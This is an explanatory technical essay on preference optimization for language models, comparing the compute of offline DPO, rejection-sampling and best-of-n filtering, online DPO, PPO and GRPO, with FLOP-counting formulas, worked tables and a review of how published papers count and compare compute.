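# Comparing offline, filtering-based and online preference optimization at equal compute

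## The three families of methods and what a fair comparison holds equal

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models. It comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, the model learns from comparisons in which somebody judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better. The usual reason for this stage is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

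Practitioners call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers. The methods for tuning a policy fall into three families according to where the answers come from. Offline methods train on answers that existed before training started. Filtering-based methods sample several answers, score them and keep the best, either to show the user or to train on. Online methods train on answers that the policy generates during training, so the training data changes as the policy does.

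Offline methods need the fewest components and online methods the most. Papers often report that one method does as well as another that needs more resources, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what resources each used.

### Preference data, reward model and reference model

The standard way to build a preference dataset is to sample two answers to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and ask a person which is better. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses only the prompt *x*, the preferred answer *y_w* and the rejected answer *y_l* (for winner and loser), not how much better the preferred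 answer was.

These labels are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons.

The answers can also come from models other than the policy, as in PRISM, and the judge can be a model too. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for offline training are now synthetic in this way. For two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Generating those answers took compute, but accounts of the training runs that use them rarely include it.

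A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. Developers usually take the supervised fine-tuned model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train the whole on the preference pairs. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that ties the probability of winning a comparison to the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

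Here *r_φ(x, y)* is the score that the reward model, with parameters *φ*, gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))* is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts *φ* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the predictions.

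The reference model takes less work, since it is normally a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. It is used to compute the probability that an answer had before preference tuning. When the model that produced the preference pairs is not available, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a substitute to imitate the preferred answers, so that the reference at least resembles the source of the data.

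The reward model and the reference model meet in the KL-penalized objective, which is what RLHF tries to maximize:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

*π_θ* is the policy with parameters *θ*, *π_ref* is the reference model, and *𝒳* is the collection of training prompts. The first term is the average score of answers *y* that the policy generates. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. *D_KL*, the KL divergence, is the average of *log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))* over the policy's own answers, measured in nats, and the positive number *β* sets the penalty per nat. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty discourages the policy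 from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

### One prompt through six methods

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software system for RLHF, distinguishes three kinds of work a model can do in such a run. A model reads when it makes one forward pass over a finished answer, processing all the tokens at once. It generates when it writes an answer token by token, with one forward pass per token. It learns when it makes a forward pass, then a backward pass that computes how each parameter should change, and then updates its parameters. We can use these terms to trace the question about the South African president through all six methods.

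Offline direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers already stored in the dataset. The reference model computes the probability of each answer, and the policy trains on both. The method generates no new answers and uses no separate reward model. The reference model's probabilities never change, so developers can compute them once and store them, as Lambert notes.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the method from the KL-penalized objective. For any reward function *r*, the best possible policy has a known form:

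$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt *x* add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives *r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)*, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z(x)* cancels. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

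$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\}\big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *g_θ(x, y)* is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, *𝒟* is the preference dataset, *𝔼* is an average over it, and the other symbols are as before. At the first update the policy and the reference are normally identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is *−log 0.5*, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the Ramaphosa answer by 2 nats and lowers that of the Zuma answer by 3. The difference between the two changes is 5 nats. With *β* = 0.1, the logistic function acts on 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly change the parameters most.

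In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels, but they learn from different answers. DPO uses stored pairs, which may come from a model unlike the policy to begin with, and the policy moves further from that model with every update.

In **rejection-sampling fine-tuning**, the policy generates *n* answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them all. Lambert reports that successful uses typically generate 10 to 30 answers or more. The policy is then trained on the highest-scoring answer with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning, and needs no reference model. In a variant, developers keep the best answers across the whole set of prompts, so a prompt with only poor answers may contribute nothing. In both versions, most of the generated text is scored but not used for training, and fine-tuning takes only a small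 part of the compute.

In **best-of-n**, the policy generates *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. No model is trained, but the procedure is repeated for every question, so the total compute grows with usage. Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of answers away from that of the reference model, and this shift can be measured as a KL divergence.

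**Online DPO.** *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the current policy generates two answers and a second language model, the annotator, picks the better one. The reference model computes the log-probability of each answer, a training step with the DPO loss updates the policy, and the updated policy generates the answers to the next prompts. Guo and colleagues present each pair to the annotator in both orders and average the scores, because language models tend to favour the answer in one position. Their annotator is also larger than the policy, so judging a pair can take more compute than generating it. Other versions use a reward model as the judge, or generate more than two answers and train on the best and the worst.

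Semi-online methods fall between offline and online DPO. They generate answers with a copy of the policy and refresh that copy every *s* updates. The method is fully online when *s* = 1, and it is offline training on the starting policy's own answers if the copy is never refreshed. An answer's staleness is the number of policy updates since it was generated.

**PPO.** Proximal policy optimization usually uses four models. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the reference model processes it to supply the drift penalty. The fourth model, the critic, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward obtained and the critic's estimate, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes a token more or less probable. PPO clips the update to limit how far any one step moves the policy, and it trains the critic as well.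 In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the critic was a separate network as large as the policy, so the run trained two full-sized models. Sheng and colleagues mention pairing a policy of 7 billion parameters with a critic and a reward model of 70 billion, and at those sizes the policy accounts for a minor share of the arithmetic.

**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimization removes the critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the policy generates a group of *G* answers to the same prompt and the group's average score serves as the baseline. If four answers about the president score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the policy learns to make the first two more probable and the last two less probable. The usual formula also divides each difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. The reward model and the reference model each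 process all *G* answers, and the policy trains on all of them. When every answer gets the same score, the differences are zero and the policy learns only from the drift penalty, even though generating the group took as much compute as any other. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, an automatic check such as a comparison with the known answer, which removes most of the compute needed for scoring.

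### What a comparison can hold equal

The claim that method A matches method B is ambiguous unless the writer specifies what the comparison held equal. The things it could hold equal are quite different.

- Preference labels. This is the natural choice where human judgement is scarce: the training set for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* took thousands of hours of labellers' time. PPO spends the labels on a reward model and DPO spends them on the policy directly. Nothing about compute follows from their having the same labels.
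- Prompts. A fixed set of prompts caps what an offline method can see. It puts no cap on an online one, which can generate new answers to an old prompt indefinitely.
- Update steps. An update is one change to the policy's parameters. Counting updates leaves out the batch size and all the generating and scoring that went on beforehand.
- Sampled answers. This does count generation, but an answer that the reward model read and threw away weighs as much as one that the policy learned from.
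- KL divergence. Here the comparison asks how much quality a method gains for a given drift from the reference model. That is a sensible question about reward models and their weaknesses, and it has no bearing on cost. Best-of-n can reach a given KL divergence without training anything.
- Wall-clock time. Engineers feel this one most. It belongs to the hardware and software as much as to the method, because generation proceeds one token at a time and tends to leave the chips waiting on memory, while training keeps them busy with arithmetic. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation alone at more than 68.4% of the running time of RLHF; in the system that Sheng and colleagues built, the policy's generation and training together took 58.9%.
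- Total FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and the total measures arithmetic done, whatever the machine. It says little about waiting time. It also needs a boundary: someone must decide whether to include the training of the reward model, the generation of the preference pairs and the trial runs that found good settings.
- Cost per answer served. A trained policy answers with one generation. Best-of-n with *n* = 8 and a reward model of the policy's size takes about 16 times the arithmetic for each reply, permanently.

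Two methods are compute-matched when they use the same total FLOPs for generation, scoring and training combined. A hypothetical example shows how much compute can differ between methods that make the same number of updates. A team has 10,000 prompts and uses 100 per update, so one pass makes 100 updates. All its models are the same size, and all answers are the same length. One forward unit is the compute needed for a forward pass of the policy over one answer to every prompt. Generating an answer takes roughly as much compute as reading it, and training on it takes roughly three times as much.

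| Work, in forward units | Offline DPO, one stored pair per prompt | GRPO, eight answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Policy generates | 0 | 8 |
| Reward model reads | 0 | 8 |
| Reference model reads | 2 | 8 |
| Policy learns | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 8 | 48 |

The offline DPO and GRPO runs both make 100 updates on the same prompts, but GRPO uses six times the compute. The loss function explains only part of the difference. Online DPO that generates eight answers and trains on the best and the worst uses 24 units, three times as many as offline DPO with the same loss and the same number of training pairs. The ratio also depends on which steps are counted. If the team had to generate the preference pairs itself, that adds 2 units to both methods, and training a reward model on those pairs adds another 6 to GRPO, bringing the totals to 10 units for offline DPO and 56 for GRPO.

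Within the table's narrower boundary, the team could bring offline DPO up to 48 units in two ways. It could train six times on the same 10,000 pairs, at the risk of overfitting, or once on 60,000 pairs, which would match the other method's compute but give DPO six times as many labels.

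## How to count the compute of a preference-tuning run

In the hypothetical example, generating or reading an answer takes roughly one unit of compute, and training on it takes roughly three. These ratios follow from the way a language model multiplies matrices, and they are enough to estimate the compute used by every method of preference optimization.

### Where 2N and 6N come from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights in large matrices. To process a token, the model multiplies a vector representing the token by these matrices, one after another. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition to a running sum, so a model with *N* parameters does about 2*N* FLOPs per token, or about 16 billion FLOPs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

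Training also needs a backward pass, which does two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's inputs, which is passed back to the previous layer, and the other computes the gradient with respect to the weights, which the optimizer uses to update them. Each takes as many FLOPs as the original multiplication, so the backward pass takes about 4*N* FLOPs per token, and training takes about 6*N* in total. The optimizer also does a few operations per parameter for each batch, which is negligible when a batch holds thousands of tokens.

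Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, give a fuller formula for the forward pass, again in FLOPs per token:

$$C_f = 2L\big[4d^2 + 2d\,d_{\mathrm{ff}} + (S+T)\,d\big] + 2Vd$$

*L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the vector that represents a token, *d_ff* the width of the feed-forward block in each layer, *V* the size of the vocabulary, and *S* and *T* the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Without the term *(S+T)d*, the formula gives 2*N*, twice the number of parameters. That term is the compute for attention, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it, and it grows with the length of the text. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, attention adds less than 1% to 2*N* when the text is 500 tokens long. At about 61,000 tokens, it doubles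 the compute. The 2*N* estimate is therefore good enough for chat answers but not for very long chains of reasoning.

In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, *N* should be the number of parameters active for each token. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which avoids most of the calculation of weight gradients, so training takes closer to 4*N* than 6*N* operations per token.

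Generating a token takes about 2*N* FLOPs, as reading one does, because each token goes through the model's matrices only once. The model processes the prompt once and caches intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values. At each later step, it passes only the newest token through the network and looks up the stored results for the rest. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess all the earlier tokens at every step, since each new token depends on them.

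### The same prompts through five methods

Suppose the policy and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters, and the run uses 60,000 prompts with answers of 500 tokens each. Ignoring prompt tokens for now, one answer per prompt gives 30 million tokens. At 16 billion FLOPs per token, a forward pass over them takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which is one forward unit.

| Method, one pass over the prompts | Policy generates | Reward model reads | Reference model reads | Critic reads | Training | Total units | FLOPs |
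|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, existing pairs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| PPO, one sample, critic of the policy's size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Online DPO, two samples | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, *n* = 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 35 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 48 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

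PPO's 6 units of training are 3 for the policy and 3 for the critic. The critic also runs once on each answer before the update. Many PPO runs train several times on the same batch of answers, and each extra round adds 6 units, so four rounds would bring the total to 28. In offline DPO, the first pass takes 8 units, and each later pass takes 6 if the team stores the reference model's probabilities. Semi-online DPO takes the same 12 units as online DPO, because refreshing the generating copy less often makes the answers staler but doesn't change how many are generated.

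Training the reward model on 60,000 pairs adds 6 units. That raises the total to 16 units for PPO, 18 for online DPO, 41 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 54 for GRPO, while offline DPO stays at 8. With a verifiable reward, GRPO doesn't have to train or run a reward model, and its total is 40 units.

Filtering is simple, but it uses 2*n* + 3 units of compute, where *n* is the number of answers sampled per prompt. It therefore uses more compute than PPO with one sample once *n* reaches 4, and more than online DPO once *n* reaches 5. Over Lambert's range of 10 to 30 answers, it uses between 23 and 63 units. However, filtering uses less compute than GRPO when both sample the same number of answers. With eight answers per prompt, filtering uses 19 units and GRPO uses 48, because GRPO trains on all eight. Whether filtering uses less compute than online training therefore depends on the number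 of samples for each method.

The table doesn't include best-of-*n*, but this method uses extra compute for every reply. With *n* = 16, the extra forward passes would match the compute of the GRPO run after about 93,000 replies.

With a critic and a reward model of 70 billion parameters, the sizes that Sheng and colleagues mention, the PPO run would use almost 49 units of compute instead of 10, slightly more than GRPO with the small reward model.

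Prompt tokens can matter too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, report averages of 164 tokens per prompt and 145 per answer for a widely used collection of dialogues from Anthropic. Ignoring the prompts in that collection would leave out more than half of the text. The ratios between methods change less than the totals. With prompts of 500 tokens in the worked example, offline DPO would go from 8 units to 16, and GRPO from 48 to 89 if the software processes each prompt once and shares the cache among the eight answers. GRPO would then use 5.6 times as much compute as offline DPO, instead of 6 times.

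### Who pays for an offline dataset

Offline DPO takes 8 units of compute only if the pairs already exist, because that figure excludes the compute used to generate them. Besta and colleagues make the same assumption in their comparison of PPO, GRPO and DPO. They leave DPO's generation compute blank and note that generation happens before the training loop.

How much compute the preference pairs add depends on the recipe. Generating them with the policy brings the total to 10 units, as before. The Olmo 3 recipe, which uses models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, would take 4.1 units at the lengths assumed here, for a total of 12.1. That is about the same as online DPO, not counting the training of its reward model. A more careful recipe generates 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the ones that a reward model ranks highest and lowest. Generation and scoring then take 32 units, which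 brings the offline run to 40, more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If people rank the pairs, the ranking uses no compute.

One of the methods Wang and colleagues tested trains on six answers per prompt. Four of these came from an earlier project, which generated them with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues report times for training on this dataset and for scoring it, but not for generating it, which they did not have to do. Anyone repeating the whole procedure on new prompts would also need compute to generate the answers.

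Both ways of counting are valid. A team that already has a file of preference pairs should ignore the compute used to produce them, since it can't get that compute back. Anyone arguing that offline learning needs less compute than online learning should count the compute used for generation at least once, or divide it among all the runs that use the dataset.

Reuse matters most when a team tries out settings. Suppose it makes ten trial runs that differ only in the learning rate and similar choices. Offline DPO takes 4 units to generate the pairs and compute the reference probabilities once, plus 6 units per trial, for a total of 64. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes 32 units for the samples and their scores, plus 3 per trial, for a total of 62. Online methods have to generate new answers in every trial, because the answers depend on how the policy has changed. Ten PPO runs take 100 units,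 ten online DPO runs 120 and ten GRPO runs 480. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore uses more than three times as much compute as PPO for a single run, but clearly less for ten. Papers usually report only the compute of the final run, so their figures leave out this advantage of stored answers.

### Why published counts disagree

Researchers get different compute totals even for a single method. Three papers from 2026 count the compute of GRPO that uses automatic checks instead of a reward model.

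Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to play chess to study how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For each token, they count 2*N* for generation, 2*N* for the reference model and 6*N* for the update, which totals 10*N*, or 8*N* without a reference model. They count the prompt again for every answer sampled from it.

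Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, present a way to save compute by testing each training problem in advance. They list the same three parts and reach the same 10*N*, but count 12*N* to allow for overhead, calling it a conservative upper bound.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) count a total of 8*N* for a forward pass of the policy, a forward pass of the reference model and a backward pass of the policy. A GRPO run needs two forward passes of the policy, one to generate the answer and one to train on it, so the formula appears to omit generation.

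| FLOPs per token of GRPO, in multiples of *N* | Generation | Reference model | Reward model | Policy training | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Shen and colleagues, no reference model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Sudalairaj and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Gan and Isola | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Worked example, reward model of the policy's size | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

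Equal totals here can cover different computations. One of the 8*N* totals is for a run without a reference model, while the other omits the compute used for generation. One of the 12*N* totals includes a reward model, while the other includes a margin for overhead.

That margin is hard to justify by counting operations. Sudalairaj and colleagues attribute it to gradient accumulation, the KL calculation, the normalization of advantages and inefficient software. The first three add very few FLOPs compared with the matrix multiplications, and inefficient software mostly adds time, not FLOPs. The margin hardly affects their result, however. Their method used 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to test the problems and 7.3 × 10¹⁸ to train a 7-billion-parameter model, against 22.3 × 10¹⁸ for the baseline, a saving by a factor of 2.5. At 10*N* the factor would be 2.4.

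The 2*N* rule can also be used to check such figures. The advance test used eight answers to each of 14,116 problems. At 2*N* FLOPs per token, 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs are enough for about 114 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per answer, which is plausible for competition mathematics.

The compute estimate also depends on an accurate token count. In the same experiment, an update used 142,000 tokens with groups of two answers and 645,000 with groups of eight, or 4.5 times as many tokens for four times as many answers. The method gives larger groups to harder problems, and harder problems drew longer answers. The baseline, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, also discards a group after generation if all its answers got the same reward. Generating the discarded answers still takes 2*N* FLOPs per token. If half the groups are discarded, the compute per token used for training rises from 10*N* to 12*N*.

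*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola) compares methods at equal training FLOPs, but it leaves generation out of its count for GRPO, which gives 8*N* per token instead of 10*N*. The paper's own method, RandOpt, makes small random changes to a model's weights, tests each altered copy on training questions and lets the 50 best copies vote on the final answer. In the main experiments, RandOpt tested 5,000 copies on 200 questions each, which means a million generated answers at 2*N* per token. The same compute covers 250,000 GRPO answers at 8*N* but only 200,000 at 10*N*. If the runs were matched using the paper's figures, GRPO had about 25% more compute than RandOpt. PPO had about 29% more, because the paper counts 14*N* where a full count gives 18*N* (it omits generation and the critic's first forward pass). Correcting the match would therefore strengthen the claim that RandOpt keeps up with GRPO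 and PPO in training. It would not change the compute needed to use the result, which takes 50 generations per reply.

A much larger discrepancy appears in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a lower-compute way to train models to refuse harmful requests. The method keeps a stored set of pairs and re-weights them during training, using scores drawn from the model's internal activity. The paper expresses each method's compute as a multiple of that of supervised fine-tuning. For models with 7 billion parameters, it reports 2.0 for DPO, 2.1 for its own method and 688.3 for online DPO.

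Almost all of the last figure comes from generation. The prompts have 128 tokens and the full text has up to 512, and the paper's formula for the cost of one sample, in forward passes over a text of 512 tokens, is

$$\frac{(128+511)\times(512-128)}{2\times 512} \approx 240$$

The paper gives the result as 256. For each of the 384 new tokens, the formula counts a forward pass over all the text up to that point, from 128 tokens for the first to 511 for the last. A model without a cache would need that much compute, because it would reprocess the whole text every time it added a token. With a cache, each of the 512 tokens goes through the network once, so generating the sample takes about as much compute as one forward pass over all 512 tokens.

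Supervised fine-tuning takes three forward passes' worth of compute per example, so online DPO's multiple of 688.3 is about 2,065 passes. Eight samples per prompt, the number Deng and colleagues used, come to 2,048 passes at 256 each, which leaves 17 for everything else. With the count corrected to one pass per sample, the total would be about 25 passes, or 8 times supervised fine-tuning. Online DPO would then use about four times as much compute as the proposed method, whereas the paper claims a saving of around 300 times. The proposed method also samples answers from the policy before training, and the paper counts that step as a single extra forward pass.

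Averaged across the paper's tests, Llama-2 7B gave unsafe answers 25.7% of the time after DPO, 21.4% after the proposed method and 17.1% after online DPO. Online DPO's further reduction of about 4 percentage points is too small to justify 300 times the compute, though many developers would accept four times the compute for it.

### FLOPs and hours

Even a correct FLOP count isn't enough to predict how long a run will take. Wang and colleagues timed the stages of an offline run on 16 Nvidia V100 chips, using 7-billion-parameter models and one pass over 76,300 pairs. DPO training took 6 hours and 56 minutes, reward-model training 2 hours and 26 minutes, and scoring the answers 27 minutes. Their average text lengths can be used to estimate how fast the chips worked.

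| Stage | Forward units | Measured time | Approximate FLOPs per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO training | 8 | 6 h 56 min | 7 trillion |
| Reward-model training | 6 | 2 h 26 min | 14 trillion |
| Scoring with the reward model | 2 | 27 min | 25 trillion |

By FLOPs, DPO training should have taken four times as long as scoring, but it took fifteen times as long. The speeds are rough because they leave out padding (filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to the same length), but that doesn't explain a gap this large. Memory is a likely reason. DPO keeps both the policy and the reference model available, and training filled 90–95% of the chips' memory, while reward-model training used about half. Less free memory usually means smaller batches and more time spent moving data between chips. Training a reward model and scoring the dataset took about 40% as long as the DPO run, so using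 a reward model adds a moderate amount of time.

None of these stages involves generation, where the gap between FLOPs and time is widest. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second and can read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its memory. Processing a finished answer of 500 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter policy takes 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, or about 8 milliseconds at full speed. All 500 tokens pass through each matrix together, so the chip needs to fetch the weights from memory only once. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so fetching them takes about 5 milliseconds, and the chip can do this while it does the arithmetic.

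A model generates tokens one at a time, and the chip has to fetch all 16 gigabytes of weights again for each one. For a 500-token answer, the fetches take about 2.4 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Generating the answer takes about 300 times as long as reading it, with the same number of FLOPs.

The remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. Keeping this chip's arithmetic units busy would take about 300 simultaneous answers. Memory is again the limit, because every answer needs its own cache of keys and values. By Besta and colleagues' formula, the cache for a 500-token answer in a model of this shape holds 131 million numbers, or 0.26 gigabytes. The caches for 256 answers take up 67 gigabytes, which together with the weights exceeds the 80 gigabytes of an H100. The chip must also read these caches at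 every step, which takes more time. Many newer models reduce the problem by storing fewer keys and values, but it returns with longer answers.

This explains how generation can take up most of the running time, as in the RLHFSpec measurements, while it accounts for only 8 of the 48 units of compute, or 17%, in the GRPO example. Measuring time instead of FLOPs can also change the ranking of methods. Suppose a FLOP of generation takes five times as long as any other FLOP. Measured in time, offline DPO on existing pairs stays at 8 units, PPO rises from 10 to 14, online DPO from 12 to 20, GRPO from 48 to 80, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the filtering method, from 35 to 99. Filtering then takes the longest of the five, although it uses fewer FLOPs than GRPO.

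The factor of five is arbitrary, and good engineering reduces it. Besta and colleagues point out that the waiting within one answer is unavoidable, but that generation need not be the bottleneck of the whole run. Because answers vary in length, a system can score the finished ones while it is still writing the long ones. Some systems also train on earlier answers while they generate new ones, which makes the training data somewhat stale.

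Filtering keeps the chips busier during generation than online training does, which a single factor doesn't capture. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy stays fixed while it generates, so all 960,000 answers in the worked example can go in one queue. A new answer can start whenever another finishes, which keeps the batch full. An online run that updates the policy after every 64 prompts, with two answers each, generates only 128 answers before it must stop and train. Spread over eight chips, that is 16 answers per chip, far too few to keep them busy, and towards the end of each round most of the chips sit idle until the few longest answers finish.

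## DPO against PPO on the same preference data

DPO became popular largely because of a May 2023 claim that it performs as well as PPO or better when trained on the same preferences, and is much simpler to run. Two studies from 2024 repeated the comparison and found PPO ahead. None of the three studies measured FLOPs, but the later two describe their runs in enough detail to estimate compute. By these estimates, PPO used about four times as much compute as DPO in one study and slightly less than DPO in the other.

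### The 2023 result

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the simplest task, GPT-2-large had to complete film reviews in a positive tone, given their opening words. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and ranked four continuations of each of 25,000 openings to make the training pairs. In a sweep of 22 runs across all the methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The comparison did not control for compute.

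For summaries of Reddit posts, DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. When GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. In GPT-4's direct comparisons, DPO won 54% of the time when the prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it didn't.

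The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and tried a publicly available PPO model for comparison, but they found no prompt or sampling temperature at which the PPO model beat base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. Best-of-128 is a demanding baseline, but nobody knows how close it comes to well-tuned PPO on this task.

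Rafailov and colleagues call DPO computationally lightweight because it needs no sampling during training. They give no FLOPs, running times or number of PPO updates for the summarization experiment, so the comparison can't be recounted in forward units. PPO also trained on unlabeled Reddit prompts, which should have helped it, and DPO got hardly any tuning. Both differences make DPO's result more impressive, but it is unclear how good the PPO runs were. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites the result as evidence that PPO performs worse.

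### PPO with larger batches

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why DPO was winning academic benchmarks while the companies behind the best-known chatbots used PPO. They suspected that researchers were running PPO badly, and found three changes that improved it.

Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to the same average and spread. Larger batches, 512 answers instead of 64, make each update less noisy. The last change slowly updates the reference model using a moving average of the policy's parameters, so that the KL penalty doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The dialogue column gives the average score from a reward model not used in training, and the other columns give the share of programming problems that at least one of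 five generated programs solved.

| | Dialogue, 7-billion model | Introductory problems, 34-billion model | Competition problems, 34-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With batches of 512 | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

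The changes to PPO made little difference on dialogue, where even the unimproved version beat DPO's score of 0.611. On code, the unimproved version made the model worse, so PPO was worth running only with the changes.

Advantage normalization and the moving reference add almost no compute, though the moving reference does loosen the KL penalty, while DPO kept a fixed reference. Whether larger batches add compute depends on what is held fixed. With the same number of passes over the prompts, the policy generates the same number of answers, so the FLOPs don't change, but with the same number of updates it generates eight times as many answers. Xu and colleagues don't report which the batch-size experiments held fixed. Their final code runs made 16 passes over the prompts, which at a batch size of 512 is as many batches as two passes at a batch size of 64. If PPO needed all 16 passes because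 each one contained so few updates, the larger batches added a lot of compute.

The dialogue runs used two passes for DPO and five for PPO. Suppose the critic and the reward model were as large as the policy, the reward model trained for one pass, and the generated answers were about as long as the stored ones. DPO would then have taken 14 forward units, with 2 for the reference model and 6 for each pass. PPO would have taken 56, with 10 for each pass and 6 to train the reward model. Longer generated answers would widen the gap. If all of PPO's answers reached the 256-token limit, its total would be about 74 units, based on the average lengths Wang and colleagues reported for these dialogues.

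PPO scored about 0.11 higher than DPO on reward but used four or five times the compute. The direct comparison is less clear. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts, preferring PPO on 42 and DPO on 30 and calling the rest ties. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the two methods were equally good. Human judges also favored PPO, preferring it 45% of the time and DPO 29%.

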